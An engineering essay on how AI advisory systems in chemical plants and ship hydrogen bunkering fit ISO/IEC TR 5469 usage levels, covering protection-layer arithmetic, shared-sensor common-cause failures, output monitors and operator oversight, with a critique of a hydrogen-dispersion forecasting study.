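In 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety systems. The report assigns each AI system a usage level based on how the system relates to a safety function. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the identical text as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

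| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety system and can make its decisions | AI decides when to cut off the reactants |
| A2 | Works inside a safety system but does not make its decisions | AI checks the health of the switch's sensor |
| B1 | Helps engineers develop a safety system that can then decide automatically | AI writes the switch's program |
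| B2 | Helps engineers develop a safety system, without automated decisions | AI searches the design documents for gaps |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | AI changes how often the switch has to act |
| D | Is outside the safety function and has no impact on it, because of segregation and control of the AI's behaviour | AI sorts old maintenance records on a separate computer |

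TR 5469 also sorts the technology itself into three classes. Engineers can develop and check class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II technology needs extra methods, which engineers can identify, while no known methods would make class III technology safe enough. Deep learning models, the large neural networks behind most recent AI, probably belong to class II or III.

At level D, a plant can use technology of any class, and the system may keep learning while in service. At level C, learning has to stop before the system goes into service, and there is no known way to use class III technology.

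These levels are recommendations because TR 5469 contains no requirements, although courts and other organisations may still treat it as a guide to good practice (Ladkin, 2024, *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*). Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect a system containing AI, and AI tools for designing safety functions. Engineers are to use it alongside existing safety standards.

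The successor is not finished. Voting on a committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will give examples, closed on April 11, 2026, according to its project page. In October, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, still described the specification as under development.

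Existing standards give plants a strong reason to keep AI out of safety functions. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, does not recommend AI at safety integrity level 2 or above. For a function that acts on demand, level 2 means failing on fewer than 1 in 100 demands. The reasons include doubts about whether engineers can predict, understand and test what the AI does. An advisory system avoids this obstacle only if it is actually outside the safety function.

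### Whether advice leaves the safety function unaffected

An engineer could argue for level D as follows. The diagnostic program runs on its own computer and cannot send a signal to the temperature switch. Nothing on its screen changes the temperature at which the switch acts or the chance that the switch works. Level D requires that the AI have no impact on the safety function, which is a narrower demand than no impact on the plant. TR 5469's example of sufficient separation, a "sandbox" that confines the software, is also purely technical. Operators act on many other things, including their colleagues' opinions, and nobody classifies those by their effect on the shutdown.

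The definition of level C supports the opposite answer. TR 5469 gives the example of AI that raises or lowers the demand rate, which is how often the safety system has to act. Advice about a rising temperature is meant to lower this rate by helping the operator fix the problem before the switch has to act. If the advice is wrong, the temperature keeps rising until the switch has to act. Level D also requires control of the AI's behaviour, and a sandbox cannot control what an operator does after reading the screen.

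Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, points out that even an AI that only produces diagnostic logs, and cannot trip the plant, may affect safety through the operator who interprets them. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, counts operators as part of the control loop, meaning the functions that directly influence the plant in real time. Systems that advise operators in the control room are also part of that loop.

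A system that is separate from a plant's protective equipment can still affect how often the plant needs that equipment. In *OperAItor* (2026), a language model runs a simulated chemical plant. It may change certain operating targets and start equipment, but it cannot override the automatic shutdown. A mistake by the model can still bring the plant closer to needing the shutdown, as can a human operator who follows bad advice.

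Level C is therefore the better classification for advice that operators use to control a process. TR 5469 is less definite, saying that a simulation showing a human supervisor the likely outcomes of a decision could be at level C or D. But it is hard to see how Flehmig and colleagues can claim level D for a hydrogen-leak forecast that is meant to prompt action before an emergency shutdown and, if it works, will reduce the number of shutdowns.

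Advice can still be used at level C, which includes AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. Engineers then have to show that the plant would remain safe enough if the advice failed.

### How much protection an operator provides

Layer of protection analysis, a common method in chemical plants, can answer this. Engineers estimate how often something starts to go wrong and multiply by the chance that each independent protective layer fails. Suppose that the vessel loses its cooling once every ten years. The operator fails to respond correctly to the temperature alarm 10% of the time, and the switch fails on 1% of the occasions when the plant needs it. The vessel then bursts at a rate of

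0.1 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year,

or once in 10,000 years. Suppose that this is the highest rate the company accepts.

The operator gets credit here for reducing the risk by a factor of 10, and the switch for a factor of 100. Engineers normally credit an operator's response to an alarm with a factor of 10 at most, and only if the alarm is clear, a written procedure gives the response, and the operator has practised it and has enough time to respond.

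The factor of ten is a rule of thumb, and people can do worse. The intensive care physicians in London failed to reject 17% of unsafe recommendations, even without time pressure. That would be a factor of about 6, although rejecting a bad dose is a different task from answering an alarm. Bye tentatively suggests a system that gives good and bad advice in random order to keep operators alert. This would deliberately add errors in a live control room, but in a simulator it could show how often a plant's own operators act on bad advice.

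Advice does not justify claiming a second tenfold reduction in risk, because it relies on the same operator as the alarm. If the operator has left the room or is busy with another fault, nobody responds to either. An engineer who counted both would wrongly calculate one burst in 100,000 years. Good advice may lower the operator's 10% chance of failure and bad advice may raise it, but the operator still counts as only one layer of protection.

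Engineers can check whether the plant can tolerate bad advice by repeating the calculation with no credit for the operator. The rate becomes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, ten times the limit. The plant relies on the operator's response to meet the limit, so the response is a manual safety function, and advice that leads the operator to respond wrongly can make the risk unacceptable.

Now suppose that the company installs better protection, which fails on only 1 in 1,000 occasions. Without any credit for the operator, the rate is

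0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 a year,

which meets the limit. The advice can now be wrong every time a fault occurs without taking the plant over its limit. Bye contrasts AI that is right 94% of the time with the failure rates of around one in a million that nuclear process control requires. An advisory system does not have to close that gap if, as Bye puts it, the safety claim rests on the traditional systems.

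To pass this test, a system must prevent operators from disabling the protection on bad advice, as the staff did at Three Mile Island, and its advice must not create new faults. If operators act on a wrong diagnosis and close a healthy cooling line once every ten years, the vessel loses its cooling twice as often, so the accident rate doubles. Engineers have to include such errors in the starting frequency or block the advice that would cause them.

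### When the alarm and the shutdown share a sensor

Multiplying the chances of failure is valid only if the layers fail independently. The original switch fails 1% of the time. Suppose half of those failures come from a temperature sensor stuck at a normal reading, and the other half from other causes, such as a jammed valve. To save money, the company connects the alarm to the same sensor.

When the sensor sticks, the alarm stays silent and the switch does not act, however good the operator is. When the sensor works, the vessel bursts only if the operator fails to respond and the switch fails for another reason. The chance that both layers fail is therefore

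0.005 + 0.995 × 0.10 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0055,

compared with 0.001 for separate sensors. The vessel now bursts about once in 1,800 years instead of once in 10,000.

Half of the switch's failures also silence the alarm. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats two layers of protection at once. As a result, the operator's response reduces risk by a factor of about 1.8 instead of 10. Better training would hardly help, because even a perfect operator could achieve only a factor of 2.

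An advisory system that reads only this temperature sensor would also show a normal temperature, and its agreement with the alarm panel would make the false reading more convincing. A system that also reads cooling water flow and vessel pressure could detect that the steady temperature is inconsistent with those readings. Advice can therefore add the most protection when it draws on sensors that the shutdown system does not use.

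The usage levels do not cover this problem because they concern whether the AI can affect the safety function. Here, the same sensor affects both the AI and the safety function, so a sensor fault could make the program and the switch fail at the same moment, even if the program is fully confined to its sandbox.

Separate sensors can still fail from a common cause. A technician might calibrate both against the same faulty reference, or both might need the same power supply. Bye also asks whether AI will bring common-cause failures that nobody has thought of. Engineers can at least list everything that the alarm, the advisory system and the shutdown each depend on, including people and maintenance tools, and look for anything that appears more than once.

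### Backups, limits and votes

TR 5469 describes three patterns that help a system stay safe when its AI component fails: a conventional backup, a supervisor that keeps outputs within a safe set, and several models that vote. Designers can use one or combine them. The patterns suit AI that controls equipment, and each needs some adjustment for AI that gives advice.

In the backup pattern, a monitor watches the AI and, when it detects a problem, switches to a simpler method or to a safe default such as cutting the power. For advice, the obvious default is to withdraw it. The display should then state that no advice is available and name the procedure to follow, because operators may take a blank screen as reassurance, as some of the mammogram readers apparently did.

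An emergency procedure must work even when the cause of the problem is unknown. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required procedures that are built around functions, such as keeping the core cooled, and that operators can follow "without the need to diagnose specific events". Similarly, a chemical plant's procedure could be to cut the reactant feed and start all available cooling whenever the temperature rises for an unknown reason.

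A supervisor compares each recommendation with fixed limits before the operator sees it. It might block any recommendation to bypass the temperature switch or to raise the feed rate above a maximum. But the right limit may depend on the state of the process. A feed rate that is safe at 90°C may be dangerous at 120°C, because the vessel keeps heating for several minutes after the operator reduces the feed. If designers make the limits very strict to account for this, they lose most of the benefit of the AI, since it can recommend little beyond what the limits already dictate.

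Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, developed a way to test recommendations from language models against such rules. The company Refiant and Imperial College London produced it, with versions for a chemical reactor and a distillation column. Each recommendation has to pass five checks:

1. The record of the recommendation is complete.
2. The evidence is valid.
3. The system has understood the hazard.
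4. The plant's procedures and the system's authority allow the action.
5. The predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

A recommendation that fails any check is rejected, however well it does on the others. For example, a recommendation might correctly diagnose a loss of cooling but still fail because it relied on a suspect flow meter. The plant's engineers set how far into the future the consequence check covers, so a recommendation cannot pass by leaving out delayed effects. It also cannot give the model more authority on the grounds that the situation requires it. "Verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as valid recommendations, and one test case requires the model to refer the problem to someone with more authority.

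Misra and colleagues designed this for testing before use and do not present it as a guard for a live plant. People also write the rules, so a mistake in a rule can go undetected. A greater limitation is that any supervisor can stop dangerous advice but not all wrong advice. For example, "start the standby pump" is within every limit even when the real cause of the problem is too rich a mixture.

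Voting is meant to catch wrong answers of that kind. Suppose three diagnostic models are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong in only 2.8% of cases. But if half of each model's errors come from cases that all three get wrong, the figure is 5.8%. The display can show the operator any disagreement between the models, but if all three make the same mistake, the operator sees a unanimous wrong diagnosis.

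TR 5469 recommends using models that differ in their development teams, training data, hardware, sensors or type of technology, to make shared errors less likely. Three models trained on different data still share a fault if they use the same broken thermometer. If a plant relies on voting between models for safety, simulation should show that the models have no common-cause failures. This is hard to show because a simulation can include only the faults that somebody thought of.

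### Guards and monitors

A supervisor or a backup is useful only if something detects that the advice has become unreliable. An input guard checks the data before the AI uses them. It can reject a temperature of −400°C, which is physically impossible, or a flow reading that has stayed the same to the last decimal place for an hour, which suggests a stuck instrument.

Unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect. A temperature of 120°C and a low flow of one reactant may each be common in the training data but never occur together, and a check of each range would still accept them. Statistical methods can look for unusual combinations, but Adelard notes that they depend on how well the training data match real operation, and concludes that plants should not rely heavily on them.

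Adelard's alternative is to restrict the AI to a narrower range of conditions that conventional equipment can check. This range becomes the system's competence envelope, the conditions in which engineers have shown it to work. For example, the diagnostic program could run only with the standard recipe at full production. It would then be unavailable during start-up, when operators might also want help, but it would not give advice in conditions it had never encountered.

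Other monitors check the AI's internal state or its outputs. The most common internal signal is the model's confidence. Adelard advises against treating it as a probability or using it in reliability calculations. This is stricter than necessary for familiar faults, where engineers can recalibrate the confidence score, but TR 5469 warns that classifiers often fail by giving wrong answers with high confidence. An output monitor can catch a forecast that breaks the laws of physics, but not a plausible wrong diagnosis.

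Because of these limits, a plant should give monitors of this kind no credit in its accident calculation. They are still worth having because each bad diagnosis they catch is one less for the operator to find. When a monitor raises a false alarm, the operator loses good advice, but this does not affect the shutdown.

A monitor also has to withdraw bad advice early enough for the operator to act. Suppose the vessel will reach its limit in 12 minutes, the operator needs six minutes to find the fault without help, and the standby pump takes two minutes to work. The monitor then has to withdraw the advice within four minutes. Otherwise, the operator will have spent too long on the wrong diagnosis to avoid a shutdown.

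Engineers also have to repeat their tests after every update. According to Adelard, a change to the training data or the model can introduce errors that seem unrelated to the change, whereas engineers can usually show that a repair to conventional software has not affected the rest of it. A plant that accepts automatic updates from a supplier may therefore be using a different advisory system from the one it tested.

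### Who may switch the system off, and which design to choose

Someone must also be able to withdraw the advice when the monitors miss a problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three layers of human oversight. Some people correct or halt individual outputs as they appear. Others watch performance over many cases and can have the system redesigned or retrained. A third group enforces regulations and contracts. In the chemical plant, these could be the operator, the person responsible for the description of how the system is used, and a compliance officer.

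Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight becomes an illusion when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. An operator who would be blamed for following bad advice should therefore be able to turn the advice off without asking. This is safe as long as the operator has practised working without it. The owner should decide when to turn it back on, because the operator may not be able to see whether anyone has fixed the cause of the bad advice.

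When a plant relies on advice for its safety, a crew that silences the advice because of false alarms removes a layer of protection. The crew should have to follow the same steps as when they remove the temperature switch for repair, which may mean providing other protection or stopping the reaction.

Advice that operators must obey, like a collision-avoidance instruction, needs the same engineering and evidence as an automatic safety function. It may be impossible to produce that evidence for a machine-learning program that diagnoses hundreds of faults. Adelard thinks AI will most likely not be an option in certain highly critical applications.

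A plant can use its answers to the six questions about the deployment context to choose one of the following designs. It can also combine fixed limits with abstention, and use either with a system that has no route to the controls.

| Context | Design | Reason | Who may switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant meets its accident limit with no credit for the operator, and the operator has time and separate evidence to check the advice | Advice with no route to the controls | An error costs time or an unnecessary shutdown, but independent protection prevents the accident | The operator, at any time |
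| As above, but some actions could cause a new fault or disable protection | Recommendations checked against fixed limits | The limits block the most harmful advice, and the operator checks the rest | The operator may turn off the advice, but only safety engineers may change the limits |
| Conditions may leave the system's competence envelope, and operators can manage in time without it | Abstention with a manual procedure | A wrong diagnosis would delay the operator more than no diagnosis | The monitor or the operator, and the owner decides when to restore it |
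| The operator has no time to check, or the plant needs the advice to meet its accident limit | Advice engineered to the standard of a safety function | An error in the advice becomes an error in the action | Authorised staff only, with other protection in place or the process stopped |
| As in the row above, but nobody can show that the advice is reliable enough | No advice at all; automatic protection, or no operation | Neither the operator nor another layer would stop an error | The question does not arise, because the owner keeps the system out of the control room |

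## A worked case: forecasting a hydrogen leak during ship refuelling

Flehmig and colleagues describe a hydrogen forecasting system that gives advice but cannot operate the controls. It would advise control-room operators who oversee the refuelling (bunkering) of a ship with compressed hydrogen from the shore. If hydrogen leaks into an enclosed space on the ship, the system forecasts how the gas will spread, so that the operators can act before an automatic shutdown stops the refuelling.

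Hydrogen has no colour or smell and takes very little energy to ignite. It burns in air at concentrations from 4% (its lower flammability limit) to 75% by volume. The main concern here is the tank connection space, a compartment where pipes join the fuel tank and leaking gas can collect.

When one sensor, or an agreed group of them, detects hydrogen above 4%, the emergency shutdown closes the valves and stops the pumps. Operators can also trigger it by hand. A shutdown is costly and disruptive, so operators would rather deal with a small leak earlier, for example by slowing the refuelling or turning on fans. Ordinary sensors show only the present concentration, and a detailed simulation of the gas takes hours.

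Acting earlier could also make the refuelling safer. At 4% hydrogen, the gas around the sensor can already burn, and the shutdown cuts off the supply but does not remove the hydrogen that has escaped.

### From sensor readings to a forecast

The first stage estimates how fast the hydrogen is leaking. It starts when any of 29 sensors reads more than 0.9%. For the next ten seconds, seven small neural networks receive the latest three readings from every sensor and 15 summary figures, such as the highest concentration and how quickly it is rising. The system averages their seven estimates, and wide disagreement among them suggests the average is unreliable. After ten seconds, the system stops updating the estimate and uses it for the rest of the leak.

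The second stage is a Gaussian process, a method that estimates an unknown value from known values in similar conditions. Its uncertainty grows as the conditions become less similar to those it has data for. Suppose that an engineer expects a concentration of 5% throughout a room, with a standard deviation (a measure of the likely error) of 4 percentage points. A sensor then reads 9%. At a nearby point, where the concentration has a correlation of 0.8 with that at the sensor, the new estimate is

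5 + 0.8 × (9 − 5) = 8.2%,

and the standard deviation falls to 4 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 2.4 points. At a distant point with a correlation of 0.1, the estimate is 5.4% and the standard deviation is still almost 4 points.

The actual model does this with about 78,000 readings from past leaks. It compares the time since the leak began, the leak rate and the position in the space, and can forecast the hydrogen concentration where there is no sensor.

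The live readings affect the forecast only through the estimated leak rate, so the forecast stops responding to the sensors after the first ten seconds. It doesn't change if a crack widens a minute later. It also doesn't change if the operator turns on a fan, because the model has no input for ventilation. The system can recommend ventilation but cannot show whether it is working. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to extend the model to include such measures.

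### Three zones and two safeguards

The display would sort forecasts into three zones. When the forecast is well below the limit, the display would show the trend and the operator would keep monitoring. When the forecast approaches the limit, it would recommend preventive action, such as slower refuelling, water sprinklers or ventilation. When the forecast reaches the limit, the automatic shutdown would be ready to trigger if the sensor readings also exceed 4%.

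Flehmig and colleagues do not specify where the middle zone begins, or whether it depends on the best estimate or the top of the range. Suppose the best estimate is 2% and the range runs from 0.3% to 6%. The operator should carry on if the zone depends on the best estimate, but the top of the range shows that the gas may reach the limit. The design also gives no advice on manual shutdown in the third zone, where the operator has the strongest reason to consider it.

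The design also includes an input guard, with rules written by an expert, and a monitor that would flag unfamiliar leaks and unusual behaviour inside the models. The design relies on both to limit the harm from a bad leak-rate estimate, but they still have to be built. Without them, the operator's main warnings of a bad forecast are disagreement among the seven networks and a wide range.

### Accuracy near the limit

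The average error of the second stage is 1.76 percentage points in volume fraction. Flehmig and colleagues say this approaches the precision of the sensors, which is about 1 point. But they gave the model the true leak rate, which nobody would know during a real leak. With the estimated rate, the average error is 2.49 points, or 62% of the 4% limit. If the system forecasts 2%, an error of that size could mean a true concentration of about 4.5%.

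The test readings averaged 10%, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, so guessing 10% every time would give a root-mean-square error (a measure that gives extra weight to large mistakes) of 4.9 points. The full system's error is 3.2 points, about a third lower. The system has learned something about how hydrogen spreads, but much less than a comparison with sensor precision suggests.

The average of 10% also shows that many test readings came from conditions in which a real shutdown system would already have acted. An operator needs to know how accurate the forecast is between about 1% and 5%, but there are no separate results for that range. The second stage was neither trained nor tested on readings below 0.9%, which make up about 36% of the full dataset, so its accuracy figures do not show whether it can predict when gas will first reach a part of the space.

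### What the ranges tell an operator

The system's ranges contained the true reading more often than they promised.

| Stated coverage | Readings inside the range | Average width, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.3% | 4.4 |
| 68% | 94.9% | 6.5 |
| 90% | 98.7% | 10.8 |
| 95% | 99.0% | 12.8 |

The average 95% range is more than three times as wide as the distance from zero to the 4% limit. Because concentrations cannot be negative, a range that wide always extends above the limit, so it can never support an all-clear. It can support a firm warning when it lies entirely above the limit, as a range from 6% to 18.8% does. From a range of 1% to 13.8%, the operator can conclude only that the gas may or may not become flammable.

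A range like that can still justify a minor precaution. Under the cost-loss rule, turning on a fan is worthwhile even if the chance of reaching 4% is fairly small. The display could show that chance directly, since the model already calculates the probabilities behind the range.

The ranges could also be narrower. Those labelled 68% held 94.9% of the readings, so engineers could relabel them as 95% ranges and halve the average width to 6.5 points. That average is still too wide for an all-clear, but the width varies with concentration. The model uses a beta distribution, a probability curve confined between 0 and 100%, whose spread is typically proportional to √(*c*(1 − *c*)), where *c* is the forecast concentration as a fraction. If the model follows this pattern, a range around 2% is slightly less than half as wide as one around 10%. The relabelled range at 2% might then run from about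 0.5% to 3.5%, which would be narrow enough for a useful all-clear.

This is a rough estimate. The published results do not give the widths at low concentrations or the coverage of the two stages working together. In use, the second stage would treat the estimated leak rate as exact, so its ranges would leave out the uncertainty in that estimate.

### Whether the warning comes in time

A correct forecast is useful only if it arrives early enough. Suppose the system detects a leak 25 seconds before the first sensor reaches 4%. The system needs ten seconds to settle its leak-rate estimate and perhaps three to calculate the forecast. If the operator takes ten seconds to read it and respond, the fans have two seconds to take effect. The system could make a forecast during the first ten seconds, but with less evidence. Flehmig and colleagues do not report how long before the limit their warnings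 would appear or how many leaks the system would miss.

They expect forecasts of up to 20 time steps to take seconds to calculate. If a step is the interval between readings in their data, about 0.6 seconds, 20 steps cover only 12 or 13 seconds. Longer steps would be more useful. In the experiments, the concentration rose for 50 to 100 seconds and then levelled off, so an operator could use a forecast of the final level to judge whether the concentration was likely to reach 4% at all.

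Some leaks would be too fast for any forecast of this kind. Hammer, Leisner and colleagues (2025) warn in *Study investigating the safety of hydrogen as fuel on ships*, written for the European Maritime Safety Agency, that a leak of around 0.1 kilograms per second can create an explosive atmosphere within a few seconds. That rate is about 80 times that of the largest leak in the forecasting data. They add that conventional point detectors, which measure gas at one spot, are too slow.

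This also weakens the case for relying on the automatic shutdown, because it too cannot start until gas reaches a sensor. Protection against large leaks has to come from the ship's construction. DNV, the classification society whose staff carried out the study, recommends secondary enclosures around all components that carry hydrogen, even on open deck.

For small leaks, a conventional alarm at 1% would be a simpler alternative to the forecast. It could prompt the operator to slow the refuelling and turn on the fans without estimating anything. It would sometimes prompt action against a leak that would have levelled off at 2%, but that mistake would do little harm. The forecast would have to prevent enough unnecessary interruptions, or give enough extra warning, to justify its complexity.

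### Shared sensors and the claim to level D

Flehmig and colleagues place their system at usage level D, for AI that has no impact on the safety function. The automatic shutdown is the strongest support for this classification. It uses conventional logic and acts at 4% whatever the forecast shows, so a software fault in the forecast cannot prevent the shutdown.

However, the forecast uses copies of the shutdown system's sensor readings. If gas collects in a corner that the sensors do not cover, the shutdown system will not act and the forecast may not start. This is a common-cause failure, even though the two use separate software. One stuck sensor might matter little among 29, but a ship's compartment may have only a few.

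According to DNV's *IMO CCC 11*, a sub-committee of the International Maritime Organization has completed interim guidelines for hydrogen as a ship fuel. The draft text reproduced by Hammer and colleagues calls for a safety system that is independent of the gas control system, including its power supplies and input signals, to avoid common-cause failures. A forecast is not a gas control system, so the rule may not forbid copied readings, but they still carry the risk of a common-cause failure.

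One remedy is to detect leaks in more than one way. IACS's *Comments on document CCC 11/3* (2025), from an association of classification societies, suggests adding this principle to the guidelines because hydrogen leaks are hard to detect. The forecast could also help find broken sensors. If it predicts 6% at a sensor that still reads zero, either the sensor or the forecast is probably wrong, and the display could warn the operator not to trust an all-clear.

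### Whether a reassuring forecast could delay a shutdown

The emergency shutdown has a manual trigger as well as an automatic one. Suppose a sensor reads 2.5% and is rising. An operator with no forecast might shut down at once, but one who sees a forecast that the gas will level off at 3% might wait. If the forecast is wrong, the automatic shutdown acts at 4%, by which time more hydrogen has escaped and some of it can burn. The claim to level D is therefore much weaker for the manual shutdown than for the automatic one.

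Flehmig and colleagues advise operators to act cautiously when a forecast is very uncertain, and argue that this adds no risk because the automatic shutdown remains. This reasonably addresses the concern about unnecessary precautions, but not the risk that an operator will wait because the forecast looks reassuring. They did not test the system with operators, so the size of that risk is unknown. It should be taken seriously because the mammogram readers missed more cancers when the software marked nothing.

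Invented figures can illustrate what a test would have to measure. Suppose operators manually stop 60% of leaks heading for 4% when they have no forecast, 90% when they get a correct warning, and 20% when the forecast is falsely reassuring. The forecast then increases early shutdowns only if it correctly warns of more than 57% of these leaks.

A port could remove much of the danger with a fixed rule, such as requiring operators to shut down by hand whenever any sensor reaches 2%, whatever the forecast. Operators could then use the forecast to act sooner, but not to justify waiting. However, the rule would cause more shutdowns for leaks that would have stayed below 4%, and the system was supposed to prevent those shutdowns.

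### Four leaks in an open-ended channel

The data came from 22 experiments and 10 computer simulations of leaks in a rectangular channel 5.8 metres long and open at one end. Six of the simulations reproduced experiments, so there were 26 distinct leaks. Flehmig and colleagues kept four experiments for the final test of the second stage.

The 14,694 readings from those four experiments make the test look larger than it was. Readings from the same leak resemble each other, so a model that handles one reading well will probably handle thousands well. Even if a system handled all four leaks correctly, its true failure rate could be as high as 53%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

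Results from so few leaks can be misleading. Another version of the model had the lowest average error of any version, 1.16 points, on the leaks used to compare versions during development. Its error rose to 2.11 points on the four test leaks, which was worse than the chosen version's.

Large leaks were especially scarce. The leak-rate estimates had an average error of 0.052 grams per second, but were much less accurate for some leaks above 1 gram per second. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low. It defines the error as the true rate minus the estimate and gives an average of −0.023, which would mean they are too high, but the text describes them as too low. Further tests have to settle this, because an estimate that is too low can make a dangerous leak look safe.

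A ship's compartment would have pipes and other obstructions, and probably fans. Flehmig and colleagues accept that the trained model could not be used in such a space without retraining. They present the work as a proof of concept, not as a system ready for use.

Ventilation is a particularly important omission because it is one of the actions the system recommends. *Hazard identification of generic hydrogen fuel systems* (Johnsrud, Hammer and colleagues, 2025) reports on an expert workshop that examined several ship designs. For liquid hydrogen systems, the experts concluded that fans could disperse small leaks but could not be relied on to protect against larger releases in enclosed spaces. An operator who turns on a fan and waits may therefore still need to shut down, and a forecast that ignores the fan cannot help the operator decide whether to do so.

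### Tests before use

Flehmig and colleagues suggest gathering evidence under a principle called "proven in use", by which a component gains acceptance through a documented record of service. For a rare hazard, this would be very slow. Hammer and colleagues estimate that a compressed-hydrogen storage system with four tank connection enclosures would leak into one of them about once every ten years. Showing that the forecast fails in fewer than 10% of leaks would take about 30 leaks without a failure, or some 300 years of service across all ships. Most of the evidence has to come from deliberate tests:

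1. Engineers should replay the existing experiments and measure how many seconds before 4% each warning appears, how many leaks the system misses and how often it warns unnecessarily. They should compare the results with those of a simple alarm at 1%.
2. They should collect new data in a space with the shape, obstructions, fans and number of sensors of a real ship. The leaks should include large ones and ones that grow after the first ten seconds, and enough of them should be kept for a final test of both stages together.
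3. They should build the guard and the monitor, feed them stuck sensors, missing data and unfamiliar leaks, and check that they withdraw bad forecasts in time.
4. They should run the system silently during real refuelling. Leaks will be too rare to show how many it misses, but the trial can show how often it raises a false alarm.
5. Operators should handle simulated leaks with and without the forecast, including leaks for which it is wrongly reassuring.

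The researchers should record when each operator in the simulator presses the manual shutdown. If operators who see a wrongly reassuring forecast press it later than those who see only the sensor readings, the forecast affects a safety function and does not belong at level D. The port would then have to change the display, adopt a fixed rule for manual shutdown, or show that refuelling is safe enough even with the delay.
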